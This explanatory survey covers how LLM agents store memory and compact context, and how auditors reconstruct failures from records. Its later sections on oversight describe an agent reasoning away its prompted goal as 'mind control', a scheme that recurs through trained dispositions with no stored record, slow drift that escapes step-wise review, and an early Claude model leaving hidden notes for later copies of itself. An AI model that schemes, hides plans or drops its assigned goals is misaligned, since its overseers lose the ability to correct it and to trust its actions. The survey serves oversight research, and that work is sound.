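The chats were a harsh test because each one joined more than a hundred separate conversations, and a summariser might reasonably treat an instruction from the first as expired. But compactors also did badly on 126 constraints that people had written into real software requests. No compactor kept more than 28.6% of them.

Whether a constraint survives compaction depends heavily on its position. In tool-use histories, gpt-oss-120b with OpenClaw's prompt kept 36% of constraints from the first user message, 57% from the middle and 80% from the last. People tend to give standing rules at the start, where this compactor was most likely to lose them.

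A long transcript can weaken a rule even without compaction. In one test, the model could answer freely or call tools, and Wang and colleagues measured how often it complied with the constraint:

| What the model received | Compliance |
|---|---|
| Full transcript without the constraint | 27.8% |
| Full transcript with the constraint | 73.4% |
| Compacted version of that transcript | 31.8% |
| Compacted transcript with the constraint added at the end | 99.7% |

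Compaction removed nearly all of the constraint's effect. But even with the full transcript, where an auditor could have found the constraint by searching, the model violated it about a quarter of the time.

Telling the summariser to preserve constraints helped somewhat. In the chats, the share of constraints that survived rose from 1.3% to 24.8% with one model and from 3.3% to 37.6% with another. Storing the constraints separately from the summary worked much better. A small model reads each user message as it arrives and copies any lasting constraint to a list, which code appends to the compacted text. The list captured 90–95% of constraints, and compliance rose to 93–96%.

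The list is a small store with one kind of record, and the clinic's R1 would fit in it. But the list isn't reliable enough to be the only safeguard. The small model did worst on constraints about actions, such as the ban on sending emails, and missed about 12% of them.

### Shortening without summarising

A harness can also shorten a transcript by observation masking. It keeps the agent's reasoning and actions but replaces old tool outputs with a brief placeholder. Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025), in *The Complexity Trap*, compared masking with summarising on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems. Their strongest model, Qwen3-Coder 480B, gave these results:

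| | Problems solved | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | 53.4% | $1.29 |
| Masking | 54.8% | $0.61 |
| Summarising | 53.8% | $0.64 |

Masking saves so much because tool output makes up about 84% of the text in an average turn of a coding agent. The two methods solved similar shares of problems in four of the five model set-ups. In the fifth, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning on, the agent solved 40.4% of the problems with the full transcript, 36.4% with masking and 31.4% with summaries.

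The agent using Qwen3-Coder also took 13% more turns with summaries than with masking. Lindenbauer and colleagues suggest that summaries hide signs of failure that would otherwise lead the agent to stop. If so, a supervisor who reads the summary could miss those signs too.

Whether constraints survive seems to depend more on whether the harness protects the user's own words, which masking does and simple truncation does not, than on whether it rewrites the text. Wang and colleagues also tested a compactor that keeps the last five turns unchanged and drops the rest, and it lost nearly every constraint planted in the first message. Shah and Kathrotia take the masking result to suggest that constraints disappear because of rewriting rather than shortening, but the experiment can't support that, because both methods kept the user's original request word for word.

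### Records that outlive the facts

A store can keep R1 from being summarised, but it can also preserve a record for too long. *TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with simulated streams of 160 tasks in which the right tool for a job changes without warning. An append-only memory worked well while the old lessons held, but after a full reversal it succeeded on 21.0% of tasks, compared with 30.9% for no memory.

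By their explanation, memory does more harm than good when ξη > b, where ξ is the chance that an outdated record reaches the prompt, η is the chance that the agent then follows it, and b is the benefit from records that are still correct. If an outdated delivery time appears in 80% of the clinic's prompts and the agent follows it half the time, the correct records have to raise the success rate by 40 percentage points to offset the harm.

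Zhou and colleagues' proposed system, TEPA, gives each record a key, such as "supplier A, delivery time". It counts the outcomes that support the record (s) and those that contradict it (f), and estimates the chance that the record still holds as (s + 1) / (s + f + 2). It retires the record if this estimate falls below 0.3 after at least five observations.

That rule alone would be slow. If supplier A had made eight deliveries in three days each, it would take 21 late deliveries to bring the estimate below 0.3. TEPA therefore also evaluates recent outcomes separately, and retires a record when there are at least three recent outcomes and fewer than 34% of them support it. Retired records move to an archive where an auditor can still read them. With these rules, success after the reversal was 95.0%.

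Overwriting old records scored 21.0% in this test, no better than keeping them all. The overwriting agent saved a new record only after a success, and the old record kept leading it to the wrong tool. Overwriting works well when somebody states the new fact. On a benchmark of changed facts, overwriting and TEPA each answered 89.0% of questions correctly, compared with 58.3% for append-only memory. So overwriting is enough when a nurse edits B1, but an agent that must infer from late boxes that supplier A has slowed down needs something more like TEPA's counts.

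The tool tests used deterministic programs in place of a language model, and a real agent might follow old records more or less readily. TEPA needs facts with clear keys, and it scored only 4% on questions that required combining several facts. In a separate test with changing user preferences, a version with extra checks avoided the damage from old records but gained nothing from new ones, so it did about as well overall as having no memory.

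### Records that lose their limits

Consolidation can make a record misleading without making it false. Suppose supplier A writes that it doesn't require sign-off for orders under $1,000. A model consolidating the store might shorten this to "Orders under $1,000 need no sign-off". In the next prompt, that would look like a rule from the clinic manager that contradicts R1.

Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, call this authority collapse. They wrote 350 pairs of conversations. In each pair, the user states a claim directly in one conversation, while in the other the same claim comes from a source that can't authorise its use, such as a tool result or the assistant's own suggestion. Seven models then turned the conversations into memories under seven sets of instructions, five of them adapted from existing memory systems.

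In 48 of the 49 combinations, at least one memory implied more authority than its source had. The remaining combination avoided the error by saving none of the unauthorised claims. A single error in 350 cases was enough to put a combination among the 48, so that count can make the errors sound more frequent than they were. The average error rate was 17.8%, and rates among the 48 combinations ranged from 2.6% to 44.3%.

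The models left the claim out 74.0% of the time, which wasn't a success either, and kept it with its limits intact only 8.2% of the time. So when an unauthorised claim did get into memory, it lost its limits about two times in three.

Zhan and colleagues next gave seven models memories with the source removed and asked them to carry out a task. The models took the action in 50.3% of cases where nobody had authorised it and in 49.4% of cases where the user had. Naming the source in the text of the memory reduced unauthorised actions only to 40.5%, while a separate label stating the memory's level of authority reduced them to 5.8%. The clinic's prompt adds "(email; confidence 0.8)" to B1. On this evidence, a label stating what the record may authorise would be a much stronger safeguard.

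Software can assign the labels instead of a person. In a test of the whole process, a model picked out the message that best supported each memory, and code labelled the memory according to whether that message came from the user, the assistant or a tool. Unauthorised actions fell from 59 out of 350 to none, while authorised tasks completed went from 139 to 140.

The crude labelling policy trusted everything the user said and nothing that came from a tool, whereas a clinic would want to trust its own stock system. Labels also can't restore what consolidation leaves out, and in this test the store kept only 256 of the 350 claims that users stated directly.

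A reader may not be able to tell from a log of prompts and tool calls what was lost in compaction or consolidation. Shah and Kathrotia propose that the harness write a separate record each time either happens. A compaction record would list the constraints that the summary kept or dropped and point to the full transcript. A consolidation record would list the source entries, their authority label and any older entries that the new one replaced.

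## Why might readable beliefs and goals make an agent easier to oversee?

A store takes work to maintain, and its records can go out of date or lose their qualifications. One ambitious argument for keeping a store despite these problems is that an agent is much easier to align with people's intentions if it keeps its beliefs, goals and plans as ordinary sentences. The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini make this argument in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023). Their main example is the simulated town that Park and colleagues built.

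When a goal exists only in a trained network, it can differ from the one the developer intended. In reinforcement learning, a developer writes a mathematical reward, and the network learns whatever behaviour earns it. One team wanted an agent to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, so they rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside. The agent learned to flip the red brick over. Another agent learned to open chests in an environment with few keys, and when keys became plentiful it collected them for their own sake. With a language model, the developer can write "Put the red Legos on top of the blue Legos" and rely on the model to interpret this as stacking the bricks rather than flipping one. Anyone can later read that sentence to find out the agent's goal.

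### The argument in four premises

The part of the argument that concerns oversight comes down to four premises:

1. The sentences in the store play the role of the agent's beliefs, desires and plans.
2. The agent's architecture fixes that role, so people can interpret the sentences.
3. The model acts on the sentences it receives.
4. The model's weights don't change while the agent runs, so a hidden plan that lasts from one call to the next would have to go into the store, where people could read it.

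None of this requires anyone to understand the neural network. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini separate an agent's personal processes, such as believing, wanting and planning, from the subpersonal processes that produce them. People can usually explain what a colleague does from what she believes and wants, without reading her neurons. Similarly, an auditor might use the four records of the clinic's ordering agent to predict its orders without knowing how the network produces them. The two philosophers accept that this may do little for research into the inner workings of networks, but they see it as a way around the problem of understanding them.

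The comparison with people is weaker than it looks because a person's beliefs are states of the brain that does her thinking, while the clinic's records are text outside the network. The network also has information and tendencies from training that can conflict with the records.

Readable reasoning does not guarantee good behaviour either. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini imagine an agent mining the seabed, out of contact with its supervisors, that discovers an unknown intelligent species and harms it by continuing to mine. They concede that this could happen, but expect the agent's written reasoning to explain its choice. But nobody could read that reasoning until after the damage was done.

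### From 10% to 0.05%

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini adapt an estimate by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith to illustrate how much the design might matter. The estimate divides the risk of catastrophe from losing control of artificial general intelligence (AGI) into four steps. It gives each step a probability, assuming that somebody has developed AGI and that the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Carlsmith | Large reductions | Small reductions |
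|---|---|---|---|
| AGI that reliably avoids seeking power is much harder to build than equally capable AGI that doesn't | 40% | 4% | 20% |
| Some systems meet inputs that lead them to seek power | 65% | 32.5% | 49% |
| They permanently disempower humanity | 40% | 4% | 20% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| All four | 10% | 0.05% | 1.9% |

The two philosophers judge that stored sentences make the first and third steps "very substantially" less likely and the second step moderately less likely. They say they find precise probabilities hard to assign, but they try two sets of numbers. The first set divides the probabilities of the first and third steps by ten and halves that of the second, which cuts the overall risk by a factor of about 200. The second set halves the probabilities of the first and third steps and reduces that of the second by a quarter, which cuts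 the risk by a factor of about 5. Elsewhere they describe the overall reduction as about tenfold, which is between these two results.

The revised figures also include a judgement that developers will widely adopt such agents, because the agents are capable, easy to use and attractive to customers who want explanations. Adoption matters because an agent design can't reduce the risk from systems that don't use it.

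The probabilities in the table fall for two reasons. The first two fall because people can state goals and limits in plain language, and the third falls because people, or weaker AI systems, can read an agent's plans and stop it. If only the first benefit were real, the large version would give a risk of about 0.5%, and if only the second were, about 1%. Readable plans therefore account for a tenfold reduction in this arithmetic, but the size of that reduction is an assumption.

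The estimate also leaves out deliberate misuse. The philosopher Inchul Yum agrees that such agents are easier to align, but argues that this would increase the danger overall, because malicious people could also control them more easily. Kirk-Giannini replies in *Is Alignment Unsafe?* that better models would make many of the harms on Yum's list, such as wider surveillance, possible anyway, and that the list omits the catastrophe he and Goldstein want to prevent. This is a good reason to reject Yum's comparison as it stands, but a complete comparison could still favour either side.

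### How much of what the agent believes is in the store?

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say their argument only needs agents to behave as though they have beliefs. In another paper, *AI Wellbeing* (2025), they apply the philosopher Jerry Fodor's theory that a belief is a sentence in an inner language that plays the right part in producing action. They find it hard to deny that these agents really do have beliefs in this sense, since "their language of thought is English!" They accept that some philosophers would disagree, especially those who define beliefs by the detailed workings of human minds.

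An auditor can leave that question open and ask how many of the agent's beliefs are in the store. The clinic has a few hundred records, but its agent also relies on what the model learned in training, such as what gloves are for and how much to trust a supplier's promise. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) argues that language models have representations of the world. Lasting representations would be in the weights, and temporary ones in the activations, the values that the network computes in response to a prompt. People can read B1, the belief about supplier A's delivery time, but it is one of many things that could affect an order.

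The same paper describes interpretationism, the view that a system's desires are whatever goals its actions promote. Suppose the clinic's agent kept buying from supplier B when supplier A was cheaper and just as quick. An interpretationist would conclude that the agent wanted to buy from B, even if its records contained no such preference. It seems sensible for auditors, too, to treat the orders as better evidence of what the agent is trying to do when the orders and the records conflict.

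### An agent that stores the opposite of its task

When the two philosophers published their argument online, one reader objected to the second premise. The philosophers had written that the architecture enforces the role of each stored sentence. The reader imagined adding code to BabyAGI, an early open-source agent that keeps a queue of tasks, to negate every task before storing it and negate it again before passing it on. An instruction to write a poem would be stored as "Do not write a poem". The agent would write the poem, although anyone who read only the queue would expect it not to.

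The philosophers answered that a stored sentence doesn't have to mean what it appears to mean. They need a way, recoverable from the agent's architecture, to translate each sentence into what it means in that agent. In this case, people can translate a sentence by reversing it.

The answer works, but it means that an auditor needs the code as well as the database. For example, someone who opened Springdrift's database without knowing its decay formula would think the agent was more confident in old facts than it is.

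The answer also assumes that code does the translating. Under R1, the clinic's agent must ask before spending over $500. The model might apply that limit to each order, each supplier or each day. If it places a $400 order with each of two suppliers on the same morning without asking, it has obeyed the first two readings and broken the third. The architecture ensures that the model receives R1 under the heading "RULE", but nothing in the code determines which reading the model will adopt. An auditor would have to test the model or watch what it does.

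### Goals that nobody wrote in the store

Writing a goal into the prompt does not make it the agent's only goal. *Goals Without Authors*, from the non-profit AI safety organisation LawZero, points out that people's explicit intentions only partly determine how a neural network behaves. Much of the rest of its behaviour comes indirectly from training.

Seth Herd, a researcher who writes about the alignment of language-model agents, sees several sources for an agent's goals:

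- training to predict text written by people, who had goals of their own
- further training to please raters or complete tasks
- the goals that developers and users put in the prompt
- the model's own reasoning while it works
- new beliefs that change how it interprets any of these

A store would contain the goals from the prompt, plus whatever the agent wrote down. The effects of training would not be there.

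Herd (2025), in *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default*, describes how an agent might stop treating its written goal as binding. An agent comparing product reviews finishes one part of the job, asks why it was doing that part, and works back up to the user's request. Usually it would then hand over the results, but it might go on to ask why it follows the user's request. To the model, only a tag or label distinguishes that request from the smaller goals it set for itself.

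Herd lists conclusions that such an agent could reach. The agent might decide that its purpose really is to follow instructions, or it might notice that a script keeps inserting the same goal into its reasoning and reject the goal as "attempted mind control". The second possibility is uncomfortable for prompt assembly, in which a script inserts the same goal on every call.

Training might not stop an agent from abandoning its goal. Training on long tasks discourages this, because an agent that abandons its goal halfway fails the task. But Herd worries that this pressure disappears once the behaviour stops appearing in training, leaving the agent with barely enough resistance for the situations it has already met. The same training also rewards careful thinking about goals, because a complex job requires the agent to choose and revise subgoals.

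This scenario is hypothetical. Herd reports finding no experiments on it as of September 2025, and he doubts that anyone can predict what such reasoning would conclude. Current models mostly pursue the goals in their prompts, although Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) warn that an agent can gradually drift from a goal stated explicitly in its system prompt. The architecture can include G1 in every prompt, but experiments are needed to show whether the model acts on it.

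### Could a plan last without a record?

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider the possibility that an advanced model, which they call GPT-10, develops its own goals. If asked to organise a Valentine's Day party, it might produce a plan that secretly serves those goals. They give two reasons not to worry too much. First, nobody tells the model that its answers control an agent, so it has no reason to mislead and doesn't know which answers would help it. Second, a long-term plan would have to go into the agent's memory, where it "would not be secret".

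The fourth premise overlooks dispositions, which are tendencies to respond in a certain way to a certain kind of situation. A disposition is in the model's weights, so it can affect every call without anything being in memory. Suppose training has left the clinic's model with a slight preference for supplier B whenever two offers are close. It could choose supplier B every Monday for years and give a plausible reason each time, and the store would contain only ordinary order records. More elaborate behaviour could recur in the same way, since a model with no record of last week's scheme may still produce the same scheme when it gets a similar prompt.

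Reading the store would not uncover this. An auditor would have to compare many orders, or swap the suppliers' names in a test prompt and see whether the choice changed. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also suggest running ten copies of the model and acting only if all ten recommend the same plan. That would catch random errors, but it could miss a disposition that all ten copies share because they have the same weights. Their other suggestion, to have a different, less advanced model grade each plan for danger, seems more useful here.

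The assumption that the model doesn't know it is part of an agent fails for models trained as agents, though it was reasonable for some systems in 2023, when developers wrapped general chat models in a loop. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max System Card* (2025) describes a model trained on agentic tasks in software engineering, research, medicine and other fields. OpenAI also trained it to continue a single task across several context windows through compaction, so it learned to work from a shortened history. In the clinic's case, the model can also tell from the prompt, which opens with "You order supplies for a clinic."

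When readers raised this worry online, the philosophers replied that a scheming model would have to work out that it was inside an agent, form a plan for manipulating that agent, and store the plan so that later calls could find it but people couldn't. Working out that it is inside an agent is now easy for a model. Hiding a stored plan from people remains difficult if all lasting state is plain text, but Codex's encrypted items are not plain text. The model also doesn't need to store the plan if it can form the same one again on each call.

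Whether models have goals of this kind is unsettled. Researchers at Anthropic suggest that talking to an AI assistant is roughly like talking to a character in a story that the model generates. They leave open whether the model has sources of agency beyond that character.

A narrower version of the fourth premise still holds. Some plans depend on facts that the agent learned while running, such as which nurse checks the order log and on which days. The weights don't contain those facts, so a later call can use them only if the agent saves them somewhere or can look them up again. If it saves them as plain text, a reader might notice them. Anthropic reports that outside testers found an early version of Claude Opus 4 leaving hidden notes for later instances of itself, in artificial tests where they mostly pressed it to pursue a goal no matter what. Reading such notes is one way to expose this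 behavior.

### When a new belief changes an old goal

A goal record can stay the same while the goal changes in practice. Herd compares this to a child who learns that meat comes from killing animals and becomes a vegetarian. The child's values may not have changed, but the new fact changes what they require. Similarly, an agent with a lasting memory could store the conclusion that the word "people" includes some AI systems. A rule about being helpful and honest to people would then apply to many more cases, although nobody had edited it.

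The clinic's goal, G1, is to keep at least 200 boxes of gloves. Suppose the agent reads an accounting email and stores a new belief: "Boxes on order count as stock." It orders 100 boxes from supplier A, and the stock on the shelf falls to 160 before they arrive. The agent counts 260 and considers the goal met. The new belief has in effect lowered the minimum, although the text of G1 has not changed.

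An auditor could see this change by reading the new belief in the store. But an auditor who checked only the goals and rules would miss it. One who read the belief without considering G1 would probably mistake the belief for bookkeeping and miss the change too.

Some records have effects that are even harder to guess from their wording. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether giving agents memories of a user's general preferences, such as being impatient or careful with money, changed the details of their tool calls in situations where the preferences didn't apply. In the clinic, a note that the manager likes to save money might lead the agent to order a cheaper grade of glove for a job that needs a better one.

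Across 105 scenarios, the agents chose worse values in 38% to 83% of cases with such memories, depending on which of the eight models was tested, compared with 5% to 12% with neutral memories. Dabas and colleagues designed the scenarios as a stress test and refined them repeatedly, so everyday rates may be much lower. Still, the memories were readable and could have been accurate. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini set aside research on biased prompts partly because they assumed agents wouldn't receive any, but a prompt built from memories can be biased without anyone intending it.

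Slow change is also hard to detect. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes drift that builds up over hundreds or thousands of interactions without a detectable anomaly at any single step. It cites simulations in which behaviour diverged significantly after about 1,000 interactions, but treats that number as a rough order of magnitude because real inputs may vary much more or less than simulated ones. A reviewer who approves each new record separately could approve every step of such a drift. Comparing the current database with a copy from several months earlier would be more likely to reveal it.

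Software could do part of the comparison. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes comparing embeddings of the current memory and a trusted reference, and treating a greater distance between them as a sign of greater drift. This requires a reference known to be correct, which the clinic has for its rules but not for its suppliers' habits. The measure may also be too coarse. "Boxes on order count as stock" would probably barely change the embedding of a store with hundreds of records, while a long, harmless batch of delivery notes might change it a lot.

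Herd proposes checking changes before they take effect. Each time the agent tried to update a goal or memory, a fresh copy of the model would look for beliefs that could alter the agent's alignment, perhaps using human-written principles. To limit the cost, the system would scrutinize more important decisions more closely. Herd expects these reviews to delay dangerous changes rather than prevent them indefinitely, because developers will skimp on the reviews and a capable agent may learn to write justifications that look safe.

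A store suits this kind of review because the harness can run the check at a definite point, just before it writes a record. But the reviewer needs to see more than the new record. To review the belief about boxes on order, it would also need to see G1 and work out what the agent would now do with 280 boxes on the shelf and a six-day wait for more.

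## What can an auditor reconstruct from the records?

Suppose the clinic's agent orders 100 boxes of gloves from supplier A on Monday, while B1 still lists the delivery time as 3 days. On Tuesday a nurse rereads the supplier's email and changes B1 to 6 days. By Sunday stock has fallen to 160 boxes, below the minimum of 200, and the clinic manager wants to know why. If she opens the database, she will find "Supplier A delivers in 6 days" beside an order that makes no sense with that delivery time, and she could easily conclude that the agent ignored its own records.

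A database of current values can't correct her, because the nurse's edit replaced the value that the agent used. An event log can, because software only ever adds to it. The state at any moment comes from applying the events in order:

- S(t) = apply(S(t − 1), e(t))

Here e(t) is the event at position t, and S(t) is the state after it. To recover the state the agent was working from on Monday, the manager applies the events up to the order and gets the value 3 days.

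An auditor could also answer that question from a database that kept dated versions of B1. The log also records the order of changes across all the records and, if each entry has the right fields, what triggered each change. Recomputing the state requires no model calls, because the log holds the results of the original calls. Even if a model extracted B1 from an email, software only has to reapply the logged result.

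### Replaying a run in ActiveGraph

Nakajima (2026), in *The Log is the Agent*, describes ActiveGraph, an open-source system that treats such a log as the primary record of everything the agent has and does. Goals, rules, tool calls, model answers and conclusions all enter the log as events. The agent's working records are a graph of linked objects, which software computes from the log. Every event has these fields:

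- an identifier and a type, such as "goal.created"
- a payload, which holds the content
- the actor that produced it, such as the user or a named piece of code
- "caused_by", the identifier of the event that triggered it, if there was one
- a timestamp

In Nakajima's example, the agent researches companies for an investor. Event 1 loads the settings. In event 2, the user creates the goal of investigating a company called Northwind Robotics. Event 3, caused by event 2, starts a piece of code called the company planner, which creates a record for the company in event 4. Event 7, caused by event 4, is a request to a model for research questions. Each piece of code waits for a certain kind of change and reacts to it, without a central script running the steps, so the causal links are the main way to see how the run unfolded.

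ActiveGraph replays a run from recorded answers, because calling the model again could produce a different answer to the same prompt. It stores each answer under a hash of the request, computed from the system message, the user messages, the model's name, the tool definitions and the output schema. The hash is a short string of fixed length that changes completely if even one character of this text changes. During replay, the software rebuilds the request, computes its hash and looks up the recorded answer. It does the same for tools, using the tool's name and arguments.

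Replay can be permissive or strict. Permissive replay, the default when someone loads a run, uses a recorded answer wherever the hash matches. If a developer has edited a prompt, the hash no longer matches, so the software makes a new call and logs the result as a new event. Strict replay runs all the code again, compares each new event with the recorded one, and stops with an error at the first difference.

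ActiveGraph also uses strict replay to enforce its rule that code must not read the clock or generate random numbers directly. Nothing checks the rule when the code is written, so code that breaks it runs normally the first time, and the violation is discovered only when somebody tries a strict replay. An operator who needs reproducible logs should therefore run one well before an investigation.

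The worked example covers three fictional companies. It produces 671 events, including 103 model calls and 48 tool calls, and leaves 93 objects in the graph, including 25 claims, 25 pieces of evidence and 3 final memos. A reader can pick a claim, such as one that Northwind's revenue grew by 28%, and follow its links to the document it came from, the question it addresses and the model request that produced it.

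This demonstration uses answers that Nakajima recorded in advance and ships with the software, so anyone can repeat it in under 30 seconds, without calling a model, and get an identical log. It shows that the record-keeping works. It doesn't test whether the log helps anyone find a mistake, and Nakajima doesn't present it as such a test.

Replay reproduces what happened but doesn't explain why the model answered as it did. If a strict replay succeeds, the surrounding code would send the same requests again and handle the same answers in the same way, though the model might answer differently if asked again. Nakajima calls ActiveGraph's provenance "total". That is fair if it means the log shows how an item got into the prompt, but the log doesn't record how the item affected the answer.

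Long-running agents would also run into practical limits. ActiveGraph has no checkpoints yet, so it replays a run of a million events from the beginning. Developers who change an event's format have to keep the old events readable. Tools that affect the outside world do so only once, and replay can recover the record of a sent order but cannot withdraw the order.

### From an order back to an email

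The clinic's log for the glove order might look like this:

| Event | What happened | Caused by |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | An email arrives from supplier A | – |
| 32 | A model extracts B1, "delivers in 3 days" | 31 |
| 90 | The stock system reports 280 boxes | – |
| 91 | Code assembles a prompt and sends it to the model | 90 |
| 92 | The model chooses to order 100 boxes from supplier A | 91 |
| 93 | The harness places the order for $400 | 92 |
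| 104 | A nurse changes B1 to 6 days | – |

The manager starts with the order, event 93. Its cause is the model's choice in event 92, which came from the prompt in event 91. She then traces the prompt to the stock report, where the causal chain ends. This chain explains why the agent acted on Monday morning, but not why it chose supplier A.

To get further, she needs a second kind of link. Event 91 should list every record that the code put in the prompt, with its version (G1, R1, L1 and the first version of B1). It should also keep the prompt's exact text, since developers may have changed the assembly code since Monday. She can then trace B1 to event 32 and from there to the email, in which supplier A promised three days only for small orders. The model made the mistake when it turned the email into a record, and on Monday the agent acted sensibly on that wrong belief.

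This explanation is likely but not certain, because supplier A was also cheaper and the model might have chosen it whatever the delivery time. The manager can establish from the log that B1 was in the prompt and was wrong, but she can only infer that it led the model to choose supplier A. She could go beyond the log and test this inference experimentally by running a fork, a copy of the run with B1 changed.

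### What a log can leave out

An event log shows an auditor only the events that developers chose to record. *ESAA* (Dos Santos Filho, 2026) describes a system for software projects in which agents submit proposals in a fixed format and can't write files or change the log themselves. Ordinary code, called the orchestrator, checks each proposal, logs it, writes any files and recomputes the project's state. A verification command replays the log and compares a hash of the result with the saved state.

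| | Landing page | Clinical dashboard |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 9 | 50, of which 31 finished |
| Agents | Three tools used as one pipeline | Four working at the same time |
| Events | 49 | 86 |
| Types of event | 15 | 5 |
| Rejected proposals | 0 | 0 |

The dashboard had more than five times as many tasks but produced fewer than twice as many events. This is partly because 19 tasks were unfinished, but dos Santos Filho had also cut the event types from 15 to 5, so the log no longer had separate entries for the orchestrator assigning a task or writing a file. He says that a reader can infer these from the sequence. That is reasonable when everything works as designed, but inferred events can't show when the orchestrator did something unexpected, which is often what an investigator is looking for.

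The log has 30 completion events for the dashboard, but the project's state shows 31 finished tasks. There may be a simple explanation, such as a task that was already complete when the log began, but an auditor would want to see it. The verification still returned "ok", with 19 of the 50 tasks unfinished. A successful check means that the saved state follows from the log, not that the work is complete or good. The orchestrator rejected nothing in either project, so the case studies don't show how well its checks catch a bad proposal.

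A mathematical proof can rule out some gaps. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) considers two agents that share a budget of $100,000. One proposes to spend $45,000 and the other $60,000. Each purchase is within the budget, but together they exceed it, and neither agent can see what the other is doing. In Sterling's design, Agentic Redux, each agent sees only its own part of the state and proposes changes to a "meta-agent", which is ordinary code despite its name. The meta-agent has a list of rules that must always hold, and approves a change only if the resulting state satisfies all of them.

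Sterling proves that no approved change can break a listed rule, however bad the agents' proposals are. Sterling also proves that each decision by the meta-agent adds exactly one entry to the log, that nothing else adds entries, and that nobody alters an entry afterwards. If the meta-agent refuses a proposal or refers it to a person, the entry includes the reason.

The guarantee doesn't cover whether the rules are right. If the clinic wrote R1 into such a system as a limit on each order, two $400 orders on the same morning would both pass, and the log would accurately record both approvals. Sterling also excludes the harness and how it records outside signals. For the clinic, the theorem would guarantee an entry for the decision to store "3 days", but not that the email supported it.

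### How often can anyone find the step that went wrong?

The manager's search was easy because the log was short and she had a suspect. Researchers have tested a harder version, in which a person or a model gets the log of a failed run and has to name the step responsible. Who&When, a benchmark from 2025, contains 184 failed runs of multi-agent systems. Shah and Kathrotia report that the best of three early methods found the responsible step in 14.2% of cases.

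Scores have risen a good deal since then. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, asked recent models directly. GPT-5.6 Terra scored highest on short runs, which averaged 9 steps, with 52.4%. Opus 4.8 scored highest on longer runs, which averaged 29 steps, with 39.3%. All the scores for long runs are multiples of 1/28, which suggests that the test included only 28 long runs, so a single run would change a model's score by 3.6 percentage points.

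They also trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of small open models. With Qwen 7B, the classifier found 47.6% of the responsible steps in short runs, compared with 14.3% for the best prompting method for the same model. They conclude that the models contain more information about the failure than appears in their answers. But some of the gain may come from the labelled failures used to train the classifier, which the prompted model did not learn from.

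*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) has a model first work out which steps used the results of which earlier steps, then follow suspicious steps back to their sources and forward to their effects. With the model GLM-5.2, this found the exact step in 52.7% of the 184 runs, while giving the same model the whole log and asking for an answer straight away found it in 17.9%. When answers within three steps of the right one also counted, the scores were 71.7% and 68.5%, so an auditor who is going to read the surrounding steps anyway might do almost as well with the simpler method.

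Some failures are hard to locate because the log omits what the agents read. Who&When records what each agent wrote, but not its prompt. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) judged that a developer couldn't reliably locate the failure from these records in at least 21% of the runs. They collected 220 new failures with full records, including prompts, tool results and the system's configuration. An auditing agent found the responsible step in 30% of these cases with the full records, 19% without the inputs, and 17% without either the inputs or the configuration. The drop without inputs is fairly direct support for logging the assembled prompt. Letting the auditing agent rerun the system from a suspected step helped much less, raising the average from 30.3% to 33.3%.

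#### Planted faults and natural ones

Scores are much higher when researchers plant the faults themselves. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small program to rank the entries in a failed run by their wording, with the most likely cause of the failure first. They tested it on both planted and naturally occurring faults. Deng and colleagues also tested DeFA on Who&When Pro, a benchmark with planted errors.

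| Method | Planted errors | Natural failures |
|---|---|---|
| RecordRoute | 90.9% | 27.1% |
| DeFA | 80.3% | 52.7% |

The natural failures for RecordRoute came from Chen and colleagues' collection, and those for DeFA from Who&When, so the rows don't compare the two methods directly. The columns also differ in more than the kind of fault. The runs with planted errors that Duan and colleagues used had about 6 entries each, while those with natural failures had about 27, which makes a lucky guess far less likely in the natural runs. RecordRoute also had 6,257 planted errors to learn from and only 218 natural failures. Even so, anyone judging an auditing tool should ask whether its score came from planted errors or natural failures.

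#### What counts as the responsible step?

Identifying the responsible step is hard partly because the term has several definitions. Deng and colleagues look for the earliest error whose correction would have made the run succeed. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes that step from the origin, the earliest point at which the state went wrong in a way that led to the failure. Chen and colleagues consider each agent's job. If one agent invents a fact and a fact-checking agent lets it through, they hold the checker responsible because the run was recoverable until then.

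In the glove order, the state went wrong at event 32, when a model extracted the wrong delivery time. If the clinic had a step for checking suppliers' promises and that step had passed B1, Chen and colleagues' definition would point to the check instead. Both answers are useful to the manager, who could fix the extraction, the check or both.

People disagree about such cases even when they share a definition. When Chen and colleagues' experts first labelled the failures independently, their agreement on the step was 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. So when an auditing tool scores low, part of the reason is that careful people disagree about the right answers.

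#### Records designed around the faults

The highest score comes from Shah and Kathrotia's own test. They wrote a harness that makes a record whenever information moves between the agent's prompt, its history, its memory and the outside world. Each record identifies the input, the output, where the information came from, who authorised it and what checks the harness ran. They then produced 240 runs and planted faults in half of them, with 20 runs for each of six kinds of fault. These included an instruction lost in compaction, a memory that lost the limits on its use, and an approval the agent reused after a rollback.

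| What the auditor has | Root causes located |
|---|---|
| Log of tool calls only | 16.7% |
| Full records | 98.3% |
| Full records without links between inputs and outputs | 48.3% |
| Full records without authorisations and cache identifiers | 65.0% |
| Full records without a comparison of text before and after rewriting | 83.3% |

Shah and Kathrotia designed both the faults and the records, and the types of fault closely match the fields in the records. The 98.3% figure therefore shows that a log can locate a fault if it has a field for that type of fault. It does not estimate how many real failures such a log would explain, and Shah and Kathrotia say that live agents need broader testing.

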